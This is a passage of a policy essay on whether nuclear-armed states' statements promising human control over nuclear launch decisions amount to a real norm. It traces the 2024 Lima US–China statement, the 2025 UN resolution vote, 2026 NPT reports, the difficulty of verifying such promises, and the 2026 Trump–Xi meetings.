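China took a long time to make such a simple statement. Shortly after the Woodside summit, the law professor Ashley Deeks suggested in Lawfare that part of the problem was how easy the commitment was for Washington. The United States had already committed to human control in 2022, so it was offering China nothing in return for a matching promise. She added that people tend to value a proposal less when it comes from a rival, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. Chinese officials might have agreed with the principle and still wondered why the Americans were so keen on it.

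Deeks presented this as a possibility, and it is plausible. The same reasoning applies to the no-first-use treaty that China proposed in February 2024, which would have required little change from China because it already had such a policy. Each government was asking the other to adopt a policy it had already adopted itself, and each was suspicious of the other's offer.

But her argument explains the delay better than the outcome. The United States was still giving up nothing on human control in November 2024, and China agreed anyway. One change was that each country had co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI, as both readouts mention. That may have made the subject feel more reciprocal, though neither government has said so.

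China's general resistance to nuclear talks must have played a part. Campbell said that Beijing was reluctant to have "any discussion" implying that it might limit the growth of its arsenal, though he thought it might talk about other nuclear issues. A statement on human control doesn't limit warheads, but it could look like a first step towards talks that would. Sullivan said publicly in Lima that he hoped it would be a foundation for more work on nuclear risk.

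Sullivan later gave two further reasons why agreement had been difficult. He wrote that the Chinese are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would openly differ from Moscow by agreeing to it with Washington. Sullivan had some reason to stress the difficulty, since he was explaining a success he had taken part in, but his point about Russia is specific and fits how close China and Russia were that year. A commentator at CEPA, a think-tank, suggests that Russia may also have pushed China towards agreement, because President Putin's nuclear threats had shaken Beijing.

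Chinese officials said less about human control than about no first use. Throughout this period they repeated that China would not be the first to use nuclear weapons, and they urged other nuclear powers to promise the same. From that position the American request can look like a distraction, because it would matter much less whether a person or a machine controlled nuclear weapons if nobody used them first.

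No-first-use limits when a country may fire, but it doesn't determine who decides. It may even give a country a reason to keep automation available, because a state that plans to fire only in retaliation needs its forces and chain of command to survive the first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to deal with this problem. The Washington Times noted that Chinese military writers have worried that AI could weaken their country's nuclear forces by helping an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines. Some Chinese planners may therefore have wanted to keep automation available, but this is a guess, as no Chinese official is on record defending automated launch.

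Another explanation is who wrote the text. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules for military AI. He said China often resisted language about "responsible" practices because it considered the word politically charged. His account fits China's formal readout from Lima, which left out the sentence containing that word, but not the spokesperson's overview, which restored it.

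Zhao's broader point fits the record well. China stayed out of the Political Declaration and the Seoul Blueprint, which other governments had sponsored and China could only join. At the Lima meeting, where Xi told Biden that the two countries must treat each other as equals, China accepted a sentence it had negotiated with the United States alone. However, that sentence was also shorter and required less, so it is impossible to tell how much the setting mattered and how much the wording did.

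### Dean's part

Dean's briefing was one public step in this longer effort, which the Americans had begun before he spoke. The conversations that Biden's aides described after Woodside were between Sullivan and Wang. Dean had hoped for statements from both China and Russia, ideally through the P5, but China made its statement jointly with the United States, and Russia had no part in it.

No public evidence shows that his call changed China's position. Sullivan does not mention it in his essay, and when reporters in Lima asked him how China had arrived at its new position, he said they would have to ask the Chinese. The call did keep the request in public view while the official agenda for Geneva left it out. A week after those talks, Manoj Harjani cited the call in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary for the Singapore research institute RSIS, and proposed human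 control over nuclear weapons as a subject for the next round.

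## Whether the statements amount to a norm that restrains anyone

In his briefing, Dean called human control over nuclear use "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". A norm here means a shared standard without legal force. If one exists, the nuclear-armed states should be using matching words, meaning the same thing by them and acting accordingly. Their words now roughly match, but there is much less sign that they mean the same thing, and hardly any public evidence about how they act.

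### What the nuclear-armed states have said since Lima

By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had affirmed some version of the principle, according to the Arms Control Association, which sees a "broad but loose consensus". The association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

Russia, the remaining P5 member, commented to the United Nations on a 2024 General Assembly resolution about military AI. Writing about weapons in general, it accepted human control over AI-equipped weapons as "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. But it opposed putting terms that other governments use to make that control specific, including "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", into international agreements, because international law does not define them.

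Russia came closer to Dean's request in the national report it submitted before the 2026 NPT Review Conference. Russia said that its president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field, an approach it called "an absolute constant". *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article on the report, welcomes this as apparently Russia's first such statement.

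Dean had asked for a statement that only humans, never AI, decide. Russia mostly met that request by naming a human decision-maker, but the passage refers to "technological progress" without mentioning AI. "Decisive" involvement is also weaker than exclusive control. A president who switched on Perimeter in a crisis could plausibly claim to have been decisively involved. Russia went further than Dean's request in one respect, because "the field of nuclear weapons" covers more than the decision to fire.

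China's November 2025 white paper on arms control is a weaker answer to Dean than the Lima statement because it doesn't specify who decides on nuclear use. In it, China said that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This seems to be about weapons acting without orders, which is a different problem from a leader handing the decision to a machine.

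The Trump administration has kept the American pledge, although it has discarded much of its predecessor's AI policy. In its national report to the Review Conference in May 2026, it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The 2022 version had covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. Dropping "critical" arguably makes the promise stricter, but dropping "all actions" makes it less clear whether one person in the warning process would be enough.

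India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", and Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports the principle and wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

The P5 appear never to have issued the joint statement Dean hoped for. The Arms Control Association's list of statements includes none, and according to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia made clear in its report that it would not work on reducing nuclear risks through the group. At the Review Conference, Brazil, the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries and the New Agenda Coalition, a small group of pro-disarmament states, raised AI and nuclear decisions in their working papers. But the conference ended in May without an agreed outcome document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles (Perry World House,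 2026).

### The vote at the United Nations

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. In the adopted text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies affirming this. The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico told delegates that it created no new process and cost nothing.

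The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| State | Statement on human control | What it covers | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Lima statement, 2024; white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; weapons systems generally | Abstained |
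| France | Three-power commitment, 2022 | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | Against |
| Russia | NPT national report, 2026 | "Decisive" involvement in the nuclear field | Against |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy and three-power commitment, 2022 | Political control; informing and executing nuclear decisions | Against |
| United States | NPT national report, 2026 | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | Against |
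| India | Statement in Geneva, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Decisions on nuclear employment | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | | Against |

Russia gave its reasons on 30 October, before the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such discussions. The delegate also called the resolution premature because governments did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and said that any declaration without agreed definitions would be speculative and open to many readings. Less than six months later, Russia published its own declaration, which contained no definitions.

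RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and that China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan thought the resolution neglected risks outside nuclear command, control and communications, as well as differences in how states run their systems. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained over the same failure to mention benefits, so the complaint was not just a nuclear power's excuse. Australia, another US ally, shared the complaint but voted yes because it thought the resolution sent a useful signal about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

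Egypt's delegate was more critical in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). He regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back".

A state could consistently reject Mexico's text and still promise that humans would make the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the text covered whole command systems and Dean had asked only about that decision. The votes therefore do not mean that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. This defence is stronger for Russia and China than for the three Western states, which had already promised human involvement well beyond the decision itself. The United States seems to object partly to the forum. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it also opposed a broader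 resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime", although it had supported a similar resolution in 2024.

### No agreed meaning

As of July 2026, the nuclear-armed states had not agreed on definitions and were holding no active talks on how to apply the principle, according to the Arms Control Association. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write that each country understands "human control" differently. One might mean a human in the loop, while another might mean a human on the loop. Governments have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

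China and the United States define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. Su and colleagues write that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, making decisions and directing forces. If both countries promised human control over NC3, only the American promise would clearly cover early warning.

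This hardly matters for the launch decision itself, because everyone understands what it would mean for a machine to order a nuclear strike. It matters more for the judgements made just before that decision. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. Pakistan's statement reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for people, but it gives Pakistani officers no guidance on whether software may classify the missile, or on what a person could usefully add in half a minute.

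### Why outsiders cannot check

Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that inspectors can count. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited missiles, bombers and warheads, and satellites could still photograph many of the launchers after Russia stopped inspections. But whether a launch system waits for a human depends on software and procedure, which satellite images of a command post don't show.

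An inspector would need to examine the software to confirm that humans control nuclear decisions, and no government is likely to show it to a rival, who could learn how to disable or deceive it. One inspection would not settle much anyway, because operators could change the program afterward or use a system with a wartime setting that skips the human approval required in peacetime. Even if the software always requires an officer's approval, the officer may have orders always to give it.

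Machine learning makes this harder because much of a system's behaviour comes from its training data and cannot be determined by reading the code. An adversary who tampered with the data could make a warning system ignore particular threats, and RSIS points out that the owner might not notice until a crisis. A government may therefore be unable to fully determine how its own system would behave, let alone prove it to anyone else.

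That leaves indirect evidence such as doctrine, budgets, laws and weapons tests. The American delegation complained that Russia had tested its Poseidon drone while the UN committee was meeting in autumn 2025. The test is evidence that Russia is still developing the weapon, but not of who or what would control it in a war. No state is publicly known to have handed a launch decision to AI, but that was also true before any of these declarations. No government is known to have cancelled or redesigned a nuclear system because of them, which would be much better evidence of restraint than another statement.

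### Are the declarations just cheap?

A sceptic can make a strong case that the statements restrain nobody. The governments gave up nothing, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the most important decision they could ever make. Nobody can check whether they are keeping their word. They have also ruled out something nobody was about to do, as Sullivan more or less conceded in Lima. Perry World House says, more mildly, that governments have found a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own "relatively easy to disavow" but have still made no formal commitment to renounce one.

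The usual reply is that the declarations are a base for further steps. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, calls the principle necessary but insufficient. A public promise gives officials, legislators and other governments something to cite when someone proposes a system that would breach it. Four of the P5 voted against a non-binding resolution, and RSIS infers that they wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour. If such statements had no effect, the four could have voted yes without changing what they did.

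The sceptic is right about the record so far, since the declarations have not visibly changed what anyone builds. RSIS's point could support either side, because governments that fear being held to a standard may also be planning to keep their options open. The promises are easy to make, which is a poor reason to do without them but does mean that their value depends largely on what governments add to them.

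### What the 2026 proposals would add

Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Under his proposal, military officials would report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. Reports and audits address the verification problem most directly, which would also make them the hardest to get. Firebreaks seem more achievable because each country could build its own and describe the idea without sharing its code.

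Perry World House has started a project to find measures that Beijing, and different kinds of leaders in Washington, might accept. It argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years even if AI itself changes within months. Much of the technology is also commercial, so some of its standards and tests are already public. Two governments could refer to these without exposing a classified program. They would then have a common way of testing systems, but neither would have proof that the other had used it.

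In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author describe steps their countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. This subject is broader than nuclear launch and closer to what the two governments have lately been discussing.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's readout added that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's development of AI. She thinks they are better judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to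 become less opaque and avoid accidental escalation.

This standard is modest but useful for reducing nuclear risk. If a faulty AI system produced alarming military activity, a prompt explanation through a channel the other side trusted could do more good than a declaration about who holds launch authority. That would work only if someone answered and the other government believed them.

### The Shenzhen understanding

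Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent's wording is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, because a major military action could also be a large conventional attack. It is also looser. In Lima the presidents affirmed human *control* over a decision, while Bessent described a human being *involved*, which might mean no more than watching a screen. He also spoke of "military decisions that SI makes" (SI being super intelligence), which seems to allow the machine to decide as long as a person takes part. But he was speaking on television,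 so his exact wording shouldn't be given much weight.

Bessent's interview is also only one government's spoken account, not an agreed text. It does not meet Vaddi's test for US–China arms control, which is that the same sentence appears in both governments' readouts. The line in China's September readout about keeping AI under human control does not confirm Bessent's rule about military operations, because it was more general. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
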